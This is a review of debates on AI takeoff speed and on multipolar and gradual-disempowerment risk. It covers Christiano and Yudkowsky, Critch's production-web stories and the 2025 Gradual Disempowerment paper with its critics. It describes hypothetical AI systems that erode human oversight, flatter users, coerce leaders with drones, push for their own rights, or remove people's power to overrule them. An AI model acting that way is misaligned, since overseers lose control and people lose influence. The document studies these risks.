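Grace's group, AI Impacts, published its review of the arguments for a sudden jump in the same month as *Takeoff Speeds*, and Christiano pointed his readers to it. Both pieces discussed several of the same arguments, including the leap from apes to humans and the idea that AI will improve itself, but they measured different things. AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. If a technology had been improving by 10% a year and then tripled overnight, that would be a jump of about eleven and a half years. Jumps that large are rare.

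AI output that quadruples every year has no discontinuity on that measure, but it is a fast takeoff on Christiano's test. Someone persuaded by Grace that AI progress won't be discontinuous could therefore still expect the economy to double within a year with almost no warning.

AI Impacts later adapted Christiano's test to eras of slower growth, looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. The cases it found were thousands of years old. They included the period between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, when farming was spreading, though estimates of output for that period are very rough. By this measure, a fast takeoff would be a sharper break with the past than the Industrial Revolution was.

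### Yudkowsky's objections

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about *Takeoff Speeds* in a long online chat, after Yudkowsky had gone through the essay almost line by line. Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, so the economy would not double in any four-year period before then.

His main objection was that a system with 95% of the technology might not have even 10% of the impact. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, but chimpanzees haven't got 10% of the way to the moon. Self-improving AI might also cross a threshold like the one in a nuclear reactor, where each round of splitting atoms sets off the next. The reaction dies out if each round is 0.999 times as large as the last, but keeps growing if each is 1.001 times as large.

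Christiano had answered the point about chimpanzees in the essay, arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as possible, so they should find general intelligence early, while it is still weak. In the chat he added that if some system could race to superintelligence in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month and would have gone first.

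Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker AI could double the economy, however clever it was. He argued that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy caused the rest of the wait. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build more factories, robots and solar panels. He granted that if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds, takeoff would very likely be abrupt.

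They also disagreed about competition. Yudkowsky expected the decisive breakthrough to come from a project slightly outside the mainstream that few others had thought to fund, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane had. His recent example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat the earlier trend by a wide margin. Christiano thought AlphaGo did so because a large lab had entered a field of individual programmers. He expected trillions of dollars of investment to leave few such openings by the time AI was powerful enough to matter.

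Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on, because Yudkowsky's theory implied little about the years before the end. In later comments they found one bet, on whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it less than 4%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did it in July 2025. That favours Yudkowsky on how quickly AI can acquire a skill. But the two companies announced their results within days of each other, which fits Christiano's picture of crowded competition better than Yudkowsky's picture of a lone prototype.

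### A restatement

In the 2019 post, Christiano kept his earlier view of takeoff. He had rejected discrete jumps in August 2014, called abrupt change not too likely in the online reading group on Bostrom's book, and defended a slow takeoff at length a year before the post. Most of Part I was already in the 2014 essays, and he wrote in the post that none of its concerns were novel. Part II draws more on technical work on how training can go wrong, but the 2014 essays had already raised the possibility that machines with alien values would take a large share of the world.

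Christiano's tone did get darker. One reader called Part I a "dark mirror" of his 2013 essay *Why Might the Future Be Good?*, in which he argued that the future would mostly keep human values. The two are compatible, because the 2019 post describes what happens if people fail to solve alignment, and he still expected them to avoid catastrophe.

Christiano therefore consistently expected a slow takeoff, though he gave a fast one a 30% chance. He still spent those years working on misalignment, which counts against the idea that people put misalignment first because they expected a fast takeoff.

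## Andrew Critch's production web (2021)

On 31 March 2021 Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or machine is the cause. Most of them are about a "production web", a network of automated companies that supply one another and need nothing from people. In Christiano's 2019 story, the trouble starts with how developers train AI systems, whereas Critch put more of the blame on competition between the companies that use them. Thomas Krendl Gilbert contributed comments and ideas, and Critch credited Alexander's "ascended economy" as an earlier account of such a network.

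### How the web forms

In the first version, 1a, AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival software firms use it to build "management assistants", which analyze a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that they can leave almost all their work to the software, including resolving conflicts among their staff. Companies that keep human managers start to fall behind, so companies in nearly every industry automate management, in some cases including the chief executive.

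The most automated companies close deals fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Some supply materials, buildings or electricity, and others run a new kind of factory in which robots can make almost anything. Together they can produce whatever they need. One company develops an assistant that does software engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, most companies in the web have replaced all their workers, who retire on very generous terms.

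At this stage people are doing well, because the web sells them plenty of cheap goods. But the software learned its objectives from examples of productive business practice, and nobody can read those objectives in the numbers that training produced. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even the directors can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. The courts are little help, since antitrust policy focuses mostly on harm to consumers, who are getting low prices.

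Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then people depend on the web for basic needs, and its facilities are too widespread and well defended to shut down. The companies no longer have to please anyone to keep producing. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, run down until humans can't survive.

### The same ending by other routes

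Critch then retold the story with the steps in a different order. In version 1b, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. The first product is a coding assistant, which companies use to build negotiating software, and the management assistant comes later.

Version 1c changes how governments lose track. Some banks automate and keep the web's business, so regulators still have records. The regulators also demand regular reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either relax their rules too or lose importance. Officials who want to shut the web down would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

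Critch called what these versions share a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that tends to run its course no matter which agents carry out which steps. His example was a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Different people may lead at different times, which makes it agent-agnostic. It may be easier to keep one friend away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by persuading that friend alone.

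In the production web, competition keeps automation going. If one company refuses to automate, it loses business to the others, and if a regulator shuts down one automated company, another takes over its customers. Critch concluded that fixing individual systems or companies wouldn't be enough, and might be harder than changing the rules they compete under. He wanted AI researchers to study how groups of AI systems interact, which he thought people worried about extinction had mostly left to social scientists.

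The argument depends on very strong competition. One reader, who admired the post and assigned it to everyone they mentored, pointed out that Critch's companies nearly always make the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes object to automation. The reader thought more work on the scenarios could address most of these problems, but in 2021 nobody had done that work.

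### Slow and fast versions

Critch described versions 1a to 1c as slow takeoffs, while version 1d is fast. A company launches a digital currency and releases free bargaining software to get people using it. Developers use the software to build decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, programs that arrange deals between businesses and take a cut of the profits. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60. Those that bargain better earn more, so they buy computing time to improve their methods. By day 90, many of them can predict very reliably how human institutions will behave. Some run anonymous news sites, which leak true information that makes companies more willing to deal with DAOs. By day 150, the DAOs are doing business with almost every major company.

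In the second half of the year, one DAO buys control of large real estate companies and starts building free houses, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by month twelve. House prices fall, and many homeowners receive cars or yachts so that they won't press for regulation. Early in the second year, a DAO gets every nuclear-armed country to give up its weapons, sending armed drones to visit some of the leaders. Three DAOs then begin covering the Earth with factories that each build five more factories a day. If none ran out of materials, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days.

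The post also has two stories about war. In the first, two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each sets its system to retaliate with its full arsenal. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. In the second, human officers make the decision, but they have public orders to retaliate and receive false information from the malfunctioning system. Critch said that better detection would help, but that the underlying process was countries deterring threats with threats. Governance researchers call this kind of danger a structural risk.

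Critch asked readers not to focus too much on speed, because he thought these processes could arise however fast the people or machines in them worked. He gave no growth figures, so nobody can apply Christiano's four-year test to versions 1a to 1c. Version 1d takes more than a year, slightly longer than the months usually meant by a fast takeoff.

A commenter thought speed mattered more than Critch allowed. In the slow stories, people have years to shut the web down, so they must keep failing to cooperate for a long time. The fast stories need much less bad luck. The commenter concluded that slower progress makes multipolar failure less likely but reduces the danger from a single AI far more, so multipolar failure would be the main risk if takeoff were slow enough. We would expect this reasoning from someone who turned to multipolar stories because they expected a slow takeoff, but Critch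 gave a different reason.

### Would an aligned company do this?

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, objected that the management assistants and DAOs fail to do what their own users want, which is the familiar misalignment problem. Christiano made the same objection in more detail. An automated company that worked for its shareholders could compete and invest as hard as any other, then spend the proceeds on whatever the shareholders wanted, which would presumably include staying alive. He asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders could disappear if every machine involved had it, and why an AI chief executive wouldn't tell the board where things were heading. If the machines could still get electricity and new factories when food and oxygen were running short, he argued, an aligned AI should put the same effort into food and oxygen.

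Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. He imagined an AI chief executive that at first meets regularly with its board so that the directors can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to stop holding them. It warns that its decisions will then match the directors' wishes less well, but they tell it to go ahead. Each board would like the others to stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law.

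He also argued that tiny imperfections in alignment add up over many decisions. If each decision preserves 99.99% of a company's remaining alignment, about 37% is left after 10,000 decisions and practically none after a million. This assumes that the errors compound. A nearly aligned system might instead notice and correct its errors, but Critch doubted that many systems would be close enough to perfect alignment to do so.

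Christiano and Critch disagreed partly about how much it costs a company to look after people. Christiano, citing an argument by Shulman, thought the cost was tiny, so companies that looked after people could keep up with those that didn't. Critch agreed about the long run but not about the early years. Some invented figures show how both could be right. If a ruthless company grows 30% a year and another grows 29.7% because it spends a hundredth of its gains on human needs, the second is still 95% as large as the first after twenty years. But a third company that grows only 20% a year because it waits for humans to approve its decisions ends up a fifth as large as the ruthless one. Meeting human needs may therefore slow a company's growth far less than keeping humans in charge, and Critch's board gives up control to stay competitive.

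Christiano objected that if the systems could do much better for their owners, and know it, but don't, they are very misaligned, and the story is dangerous only to that extent. By the end of the story, the shareholders can't collect any profits. He thought this outcome also conflicted with Critch's earlier argument that companies care so much about reliability when deploying technology that research on aligning one system with one person adds little. Critch replied that companies will wait until AI is reliable enough to give them an advantage over competitors, which may be well short of what humanity needs to survive.

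Another commenter questioned Christiano's premise that companies work for their shareholders today. The commenter wrote that companies try to raise the value of their shares, which is not the same as benefiting the people who own those shares.

Critch said the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, and Christiano replied that they broadly agreed. They still disagreed about what new researchers should work on. Critch thought large technology companies already had good reasons to make their systems do what the companies want, so an extra researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries could strike bargains. Christiano favoured alignment. Shah thought the story would stop being plausible if people fixed either the alignment failure or the cooperation failure, though he guessed technical researchers would achieve more by working on alignment.

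Christiano had written his second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a few months before Critch's post. He found the two similar in many ways, and Critch's post reminded him to publish his.

Christiano had the better case on the 2021 text. The post describes the companies' objectives as misaligned with human survival, and Critch accepted the word in the comments. But Critch also explained how misalignment could get worse even if people knew how to prevent it, because owners under pressure would give up alignment for speed.

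### How the story changed

Critch retold the story in *TASRA* (2023), which he wrote with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They sorted large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them, and used the production web to illustrate harm for which no company, army or other unified group is mainly responsible. Russell's 2019 book had modelled humanity and its machines as one person and one machine, and they wrote that this view is not enough.

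The 2023 version is less bleak. Quality of life improves in almost every country while the jobs disappear, and people may still manage to shut the web down, though this would cause decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. The companies' objective also changed, from roughly maximizing production, an odd goal for shareholders, to a mixture of profit, size, market share and status that the software learned by imitating human executives. This partly answers Christiano, since the companies now pursue what their managers wanted. Critch and Russell compared the web to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate.

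By October 2024, Critch's story no longer depended on misaligned AI. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) argued that an AI system might obey its owner perfectly, and the owner might not mind if humanity died out. He called this attitude "successionism" and applied the term to selfish or short-sighted people as well as those who want machines to replace us. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he guessed that between 1% and 10% of AI developers felt this way. In his account, these people would gain power as industries that serve machines grew, but would eventually die too.

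Critch put the chance of extinction at 85%. Of this, 35% came from losing control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level ability, and 50% from what he now called "industrial dehumanization", with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. On these figures, if humanity survived the first danger, it would still have about a 77% chance of dying from the second. He proposed building up industries that serve people rather than machines, and had started a healthcare company himself. One commenter asked how such industries could keep their political influence once humans had no economic or military power. Critch agreed that they couldn't, and said the point was to keep that power.

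Critch and Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, added dates to the story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In their version, companies in many industries routinely let language models handle their correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. People make friends with the robots, and by 2028 or 2029 are arguing about whether they deserve moral rights. Some countries grant them rights, and robots there can run for office. In 2030, robots with legal rights start joining the workforce, and they soon make up most of the world's workers, consumers and voters. Landowners find that solar panels pay better than crops, and most of the remaining people starve within a few years of the end of farming.

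Nobody in this version intends to kill anyone. Christiano's question about shareholders doesn't arise either, because many of the robots own themselves. But this version adds the assumption that governments will give legal rights to machines they can't control. The paper gives several reasons why they might. People grow fond of their robots, and train or ask many of them to argue for their own sentience. Many people come to see the treatment of robots as slavery, while neuroscientists and animal rights advocates point out that neural networks process the world in a similar way to biological brains.

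### What Critch had written before 2021

According to his LessWrong profile, Critch co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches methods of clearer thinking, while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He later worked as a stock trader and as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his 2024 post, he wrote that he started working on the problem of controlling AI in 2012, by trying to build and fund a community of people who knew about it, and that he did research at the institute in 2015 and 2016. Counting from 2012, he had been in the field for about nine years when the production web story came out in 2021. Even if we count only from 2015, he passes the five-year threshold for a long-standing insider.

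Critch's 2020 work already contained much of the production web. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which he wrote with David Krueger, sets out 29 directions for research on preventing human extinction. Krueger, then in Montreal, later co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment. ARCHES bases its analysis on "prepotent" AI, meaning technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humans have and that humans couldn't stop even if they all agreed to try.

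Prepotent AI doesn't have to be more intelligent than people. Similarly, a virus can kill an animal just by copying itself faster than the animal's body can respond. Critch and Krueger deliberately avoided starting from Bostrom's idea of superintelligence, partly because his arguments seemed to assume that an AI system would behave like a single rational agent.

They also explained why the future would probably contain many systems. Once one person can get a powerful AI system to do what they want, other people will want a share of the control, its makers will want to sell copies, and rival groups will try to build their own. Humans need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, so most large changes to the Earth would kill us. The production web ends the same way, with farmland, water and oxygen running out. The report also had a section on machines displacing humans from the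 economy, which Critch later cited as a forerunner of his story.

Neither the report nor *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which Critch posted on 19 November 2020, contained a detailed story. Critch wrote that the November post had stressed the value of research on many people and many AI systems, but "without concrete extinction scenarios". He wrote the production web four months after the November post to supply them.

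None of this shows how fast Critch expected takeoff to be. Critch and Krueger called the timeline of AI development unknown, and the closest they came to discussing takeoff was a thought experiment in which half of humanity suddenly thinks a thousand times faster. Critch seems to have published no forecast of takeoff speed before the story. In his 2024 post, he predicted that AI with general human-level ability would arrive soon and quickly, with an 80% chance before the end of 2029, and said regulators should ban fully automated AI research to prevent an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. Doom Debates' *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira* (2024), a podcast episode from the following month, introduced him as expecting humanity to avoid that kind of disaster and then die out more slowly. Both came more than three years after the production web, so they can't show why he wrote it.

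Critch said he changed his focus because he expected multipolar risks to get even less attention than the risk from a single AI, since they were harder to turn into concrete research problems. He recalled deciding this around 2015 or 2016 and then looking for ways to work on them, first by studying how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate. He was looking back eight years, but this fits what he published in 2020. On this account, he never stopped worrying about losing control of a single system, and in 2024 he still gave that a 35% chance of causing extinction.

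Critch was a long-standing insider who changed what he worked on. His early view of takeoff is unknown, so he shouldn't count as a steady gradualist or as someone who gave up on a fast takeoff.

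## Gradual disempowerment (2025)

Critch's production web is mostly a story about companies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in late January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made a similar argument about whole societies. They used the term to mean that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them there, without any coordinated seizure of power. They thought the loss could be permanent and could end in extinction. A shorter version, *Position* (2025), came out that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

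### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues began by claiming that economies, cultures and governments do a fair job of giving people what they want. They called this alignment, a word AI researchers usually apply to machines, and added that they didn't mean institutions are just or please everyone. People bring some of it about on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But institutions also serve people because they need them. A ruler who lets the farmers starve soon has no food, and soldiers may refuse to fire on their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues thought this need might matter even more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

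The same people do the work and buy the goods. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and wages have made up about 60% of the country's output for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. If AI can do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, people will have no such work left to move to.

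Companies would have several reasons to switch to AI. They can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, and they don't have to pay it a minimum wage or make social security contributions for it. Expecting automation can also speed it up. A student who thinks software will soon do accounting has less reason to train as an accountant, and a shortage of accountants gives companies another reason to buy the software. As in Hanson's account, wages may rise at first and then collapse. "Gradual Disempowerment" includes a simplified model, adapted from work by economists, in which wages collapse before machines have taken over the last task, so good pay would not show that workers were safe.

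The argument about culture is based on evolution. Ideas and customs spread from person to person, and those that badly harm their believers tend to disappear with them, which limits how harmful a culture can get. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what circulates, an ideology could spread without human believers, and that limit would no longer apply.

Kulveit and colleagues gave a small early example of a character that spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody, manipulative character called Sydney, which did little harm. People posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data for other AI systems, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

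Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and has to worry about a coup. AI could do the policing, predict protests, and draft laws too complicated for citizens to read. A parliament might keep voting while AI systems advise it on which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

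Kulveit and colleagues thought tax revenue from AI could make states need their citizens less, as oil revenue has in what political scientists call rentier states. These governments can fund themselves without taxing most people, and use the money to keep the army and the rich loyal.

In an invented example, a country where few people own shares taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%. Then AI takes over most of the work, output quadruples, and wages fall from 60% of output to 5%.

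| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Profits | 400 | 3,800 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 60 |
| Tax on profits | 60 | 570 |
| Total revenue | 240 | 630 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 75% | 10% |

The state pays its citizens 300 a year to make up for their lost wages. With the 140 they keep from their own work, they have 440 to spend, slightly more than the 420 they had before.

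But they have much less power over the government. If workers earning a quarter of all wages had gone on strike before, the state would have lost 45 of its 240, or 19%. Now it would lose 15 of its 630, or about 2%. If companies earning a fifth of all profits carried out a threat to leave, however, the state could lose 114, or 18%. Those companies now have about as much power over the budget as workers earning a quarter of all wages used to have.

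The state also has less reason to invest in people. A training programme that cost 15 and raised wages by 10% used to bring in 18 in extra tax, but now it would bring in 6.

If the companies then persuade the government to cut the tax on profits to 10%, revenue falls to 440. After the payments to citizens, the state has 140 left for everything else, so the payments are an obvious thing to cut. Citizens who get two-thirds of their income from the state are in a weak position to object. They may also hear about the plan mainly from news feeds and AI companions the companies own.

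Kulveit and colleagues used the term "shifting the burden" for cases where people turn to the state to make up for an economy that no longer needs them, and end up depending on a state that doesn't need them either. They saw the same problem with asking governments to protect people from manipulative AI content, since that would give officials power over what citizens read. Giving voters more direct power would not clearly help, because it would leave the state more exposed to whatever was shaping voters' opinions.

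Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, agreed with almost all of this in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, but doubted that the link between taxes and representation was crucial. He thought ordinary people get what influence they have mostly from being able to rebel, strike or not turn up for work. This would weaken the comparison with oil states, but the conclusion would still hold, because AI workers and AI police would take away those threats too.

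"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be rich and comfortable while their share of control shrinks. The paper compares this to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence within the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can't reliably get what they need to live, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

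### What the argument assumes

Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control even if AI improved only incrementally, though they did not predict that it would. They gave no dates or growth rates, but their account, like Christiano's 2019 story, needs a takeoff slow enough for institutions to hand over their work to AI before any single system can overpower everyone.

The handover might still happen quickly. Mowshowitz compared "gradual" to "slow" in "slow takeoff", which can mean a handful of years. He reported an estimate of five to ten years from Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career-advice group 80,000 Hours. He also quoted the AI researcher known as Davidad, who thought people might be one to five years from irrecoverably losing control but 10 to 20 years from extinction, because robots are hard to build.

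The argument depends less on misalignment than Critch's 2021 story did. Each AI system could follow its instructions while society drifted away from what people want. A ministry's AI might draft the laws the ministry asked for, and a company's AI might sell as much as the company hoped, without anyone choosing the overall result. Kulveit and colleagues said that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

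"Gradual Disempowerment" cites the production web as a match for its own scenario, but its scenario doesn't require a closed network of companies or end with machines using up the water and oxygen. People could be well fed and still have permanently lost control. The paper also gives culture and the state a much larger role, which matters because most people would expect governments to step in if companies went wrong.

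### Could voters tax the machines?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, wrote one of the most detailed criticisms, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He thought the most convincing versions of the story either relied on misaligned AI or ended with a few people holding power, neither of which is a new kind of risk.

Davidson first argued that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could copy them until competition drove the wages down to the cost of running them. If they still earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the revenue to people. In the invented country above, a 50% tax on profits would raise 1,900, more than four times what citizens used to live on. Davidson granted that wealth would become very concentrated, but he didn't see how everyone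 would lose it.

Kulveit replied under Davidson's post that all of this depends on the state. Property is safe because governments enforce property rights, and a tax helps citizens only if the government passes the money on. The 50% tax would make the invented country's citizens rich, but their wages would then supply only 3% of its revenue. Kulveit added that people can have little say over money collected in their name. Britain's tax authority still collects in the name of the monarch, who has lost almost all of the considerable say the position once had over the revenue.

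Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does today, when people already rely on it to protect their property. Someone answering for Kulveit, who was on holiday, replied that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. That seems right, because wages are a second source of security, and people without them have only the state's goodwill to rely on.

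The same defender pointed out that most Americans and Canadians could not legally invest in the leading private AI companies. But another commenter noted that AI systems faced similar barriers. The restriction is therefore a better argument that a few human investors would get very rich than that machines would.

Kulveit and colleagues proposed taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and limiting what AI systems can own. They expected these measures to be mostly stopgaps. Each one reduces profits, so companies have a reason to get around it, and countries that refuse to adopt them may become the most powerful. Mowshowitz wondered how a government would define AI income once people were earning money by following an AI's advice. He also expected some people to hold property in their own names on behalf of AI systems.

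### Would aligned advisers warn people in time?

Davidson asked how the people at the top would lose power. Perhaps a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If they have aligned superintelligent advisers, the advisers will warn them before they lose control. They would all like to avoid this, and there are few enough of them to negotiate. They will also deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish the others for cheating.

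Kulveit doubted that dozens of people control a large state or company. He thought the person nominally in charge often serves the institution. A government's AI would probably serve the government too, leaving officials to approve its decisions. If it served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and citizens and the rest of the state would resist.

Another author thought that leaders might see what was coming and accept it. A person could agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI take over afterwards. Anyone who took this deal would gain an advantage now, which would pressure others to take it too. Leaders might also fail to agree on how to split the gains from cooperating.

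David Duvenaud, a co-author, drew a historical comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. A commenter on Davidson's post objected that kings had not lost power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and James II was overthrown. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers with those examples in mind. On this reading, the history looks more like an AI takeover in a few countries followed by surrender in the rest.

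The commenter thought the influence of writers was a better comparison. Louis XVI's court read Voltaire, who was much wittier than the few writers on its own side. AI systems might similarly talk people into giving up power. But the court had few alternatives, whereas people with 1% of the world's AI-generated content might be able to make it as entertaining as the other 99%.

The argument about advisers also assumes that people will listen. Another commenter pointed out that an AI which does what its user wants may not challenge the user's favourite beliefs if the user doesn't want it to.

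Davidson's own attempt to make the story work relies on this. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of firms that adapt their systems for customers. People prefer AI that flatters them, so the firms sell it, and the developers stop offering truthful AI on some topics because it makes them look bad. People come to accept AI systems spending resources on their own projects, and those who warn against it seem to be attacking everyone else. The leaders wouldn't expect to die, so they would have little selfish reason to stop it.

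Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. Even so, he guessed that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI were a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

He thought the story worked best if AI was slightly misaligned but not seeking power, and he doubted that this state would last. Millions of AIs doing research, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, would have years to improve alignment. They would probably either succeed or turn out to be sabotaging the work, and sabotage would be the older story about deceptive AI.

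Some of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". Kulveit thought the gradual-disempowerment story holds if "aligned" means that a system does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants without doing anything terrible. He agreed that the story fails if "aligned" means that the system does what humanity would want after careful reflection. Davidson said he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment even under the weaker definition, so they also disagree about whether obedient AI is enough.

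Davidson also suggested waiting to work on the problem until it appears, because it should develop slowly enough for people to study it and use AI to help. Mowshowitz thought asking an aligned AI for a solution might work, but warned that some steps can't be undone. If companies had already given everyone access to superintelligent systems, for example, people might have few options left.

### Competition and protest

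The economist Tyler Cowen responded by asking when humans had ever been in control. He didn't expect AI systems to band together against people, and thought it more likely that they would keep one another in check. Mowshowitz replied that people in the scenario hand over decisions because rivals who do so are winning, without anyone banding together, and that more competition between AI systems would make this worse. He also argued that AI systems keeping one another in check wouldn't necessarily help people, just as the checks and balances between people don't help monkeys.

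Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, objected in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out conflict. He complained that every feedback loop in the paper makes things worse, whereas real societies notice change, argue about it and organise against it. He also pointed out that people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Fear of advanced AI might similarly cause upheaval before the technology arrives, and he called such an upheaval a social singularity.

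Jedlička had a good point about protest, which Kulveit and colleagues discussed mainly as something AI police could suppress. But their paper also discussed laws, taxes and cultural norms that might slow the process, and argued that competition would weaken these. Neither side has shown how strong the resistance would be. Historical comparisons help only a little, because in earlier conflicts over technology, governments and employers still needed people.

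A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum made nearly the opposite objection, that Kulveit and colleagues were too optimistic about the present. They assumed that institutions mostly serve people now, but the reader thought American schools, media and government had already started to serve other goals. If so, people may start out less able to notice and correct the problem than Kulveit and colleagues assumed.

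### Experiments and models since 2025

The authors quickly tried to get other people working on the subject. On 29 May 2025 Raymond Douglas, who shared first authorship with Kulveit, published *Gradual disempowerment: Concrete research projects*. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours. Four of the six authors then mentored the project behind GideonF (2025), *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, which examined how people might lose power even if they could turn their AI systems off. 80,000 Hours added the problem to its career advice with *Gradual disempowerment*.

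*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tests the claim that AI which helps its own user may still harm others. Researchers placed a simulated assistant, its user and a bystander in small grid worlds. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to infer its user's goal and help achieve it, the bystander lost power in 96% of the worlds. When it tried to maximise its user's power to affect the world, the figure was 27%. More capable assistants did not always do more damage. The results support the idea that looking after one user isn't enough to protect others, though grid worlds leave out the laws and bargaining that protect bystanders in real life.

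Researchers also looked for signs of disempowerment in real chatbot conversations, and Douglas shared the results, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), on LessWrong in January 2026. The researchers looked for people whose reliance on AI distorted their picture of reality or led them to judgments and actions that didn't reflect their own values. They did not count deferring to a chatbot as harmful in itself. They thought such reliance could lead to gradual disempowerment, because if people working with AI in this way outcompete people working alone, important work may increasingly reflect values that nobody really holds.

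*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a formal model that bears on the hope that advisers will save people. It measures a person's loss as the difference between what they could have achieved without an adviser and what they can expect to achieve with one, judged by the goals they had at the start. Someone who could have reached 10 alone and now expects to reach 7 has lost 3. In the model, as the adviser's influence grows, the person can secure less by their own choices, even if their goals stay the same. Good advice can make up for some of this, and the person may still come out ahead, but they depend more on the adviser staying good.

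In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo argued that the main cause of gradual disempowerment would be governments' habit of focusing on whatever is most visible. Once AI allocates resources on that basis, Sahoo argued, institutions would see careful human discussion as a wasteful delay and cut it, leaving people no way to challenge the result. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) called for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment in military systems, where people might give up authority before anyone noticed.

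*The Veto Variable* (2026) reaches the same ending without competition between AIs. It describes a single AI with a sound goal, human welfare, which finds that people's power to overrule it hinders that goal and that removing this power barely lowers the welfare it measures. People would keep their formal authority but could no longer use it. If this is right, avoiding a multipolar world would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, and the idea is no longer limited to those who expect many competing AI systems.

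### Who the six authors were

Kulveit worked in physics before moving into AI safety, and was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. By 2025 he was at Charles University in Prague, in a group that studies how to align complex systems made up of people and AI. He wrote about alignment on LessWrong in December 2018, six years before the paper. In 2022 he wrote about the takeoff debate, arguing that many disagreements about AI safety come down to whether people expect AI progress to be continuous.

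Kulveit's doubts about obedient AI predate the paper. In 2023 he published an essay on what an AI should do when the wishes of the person it serves conflict with one another. He later recalled disagreeing with Christiano about this years earlier. Kulveit thought an AI trying to work out what such a person really wants could end up almost anywhere, including somewhere very bad.

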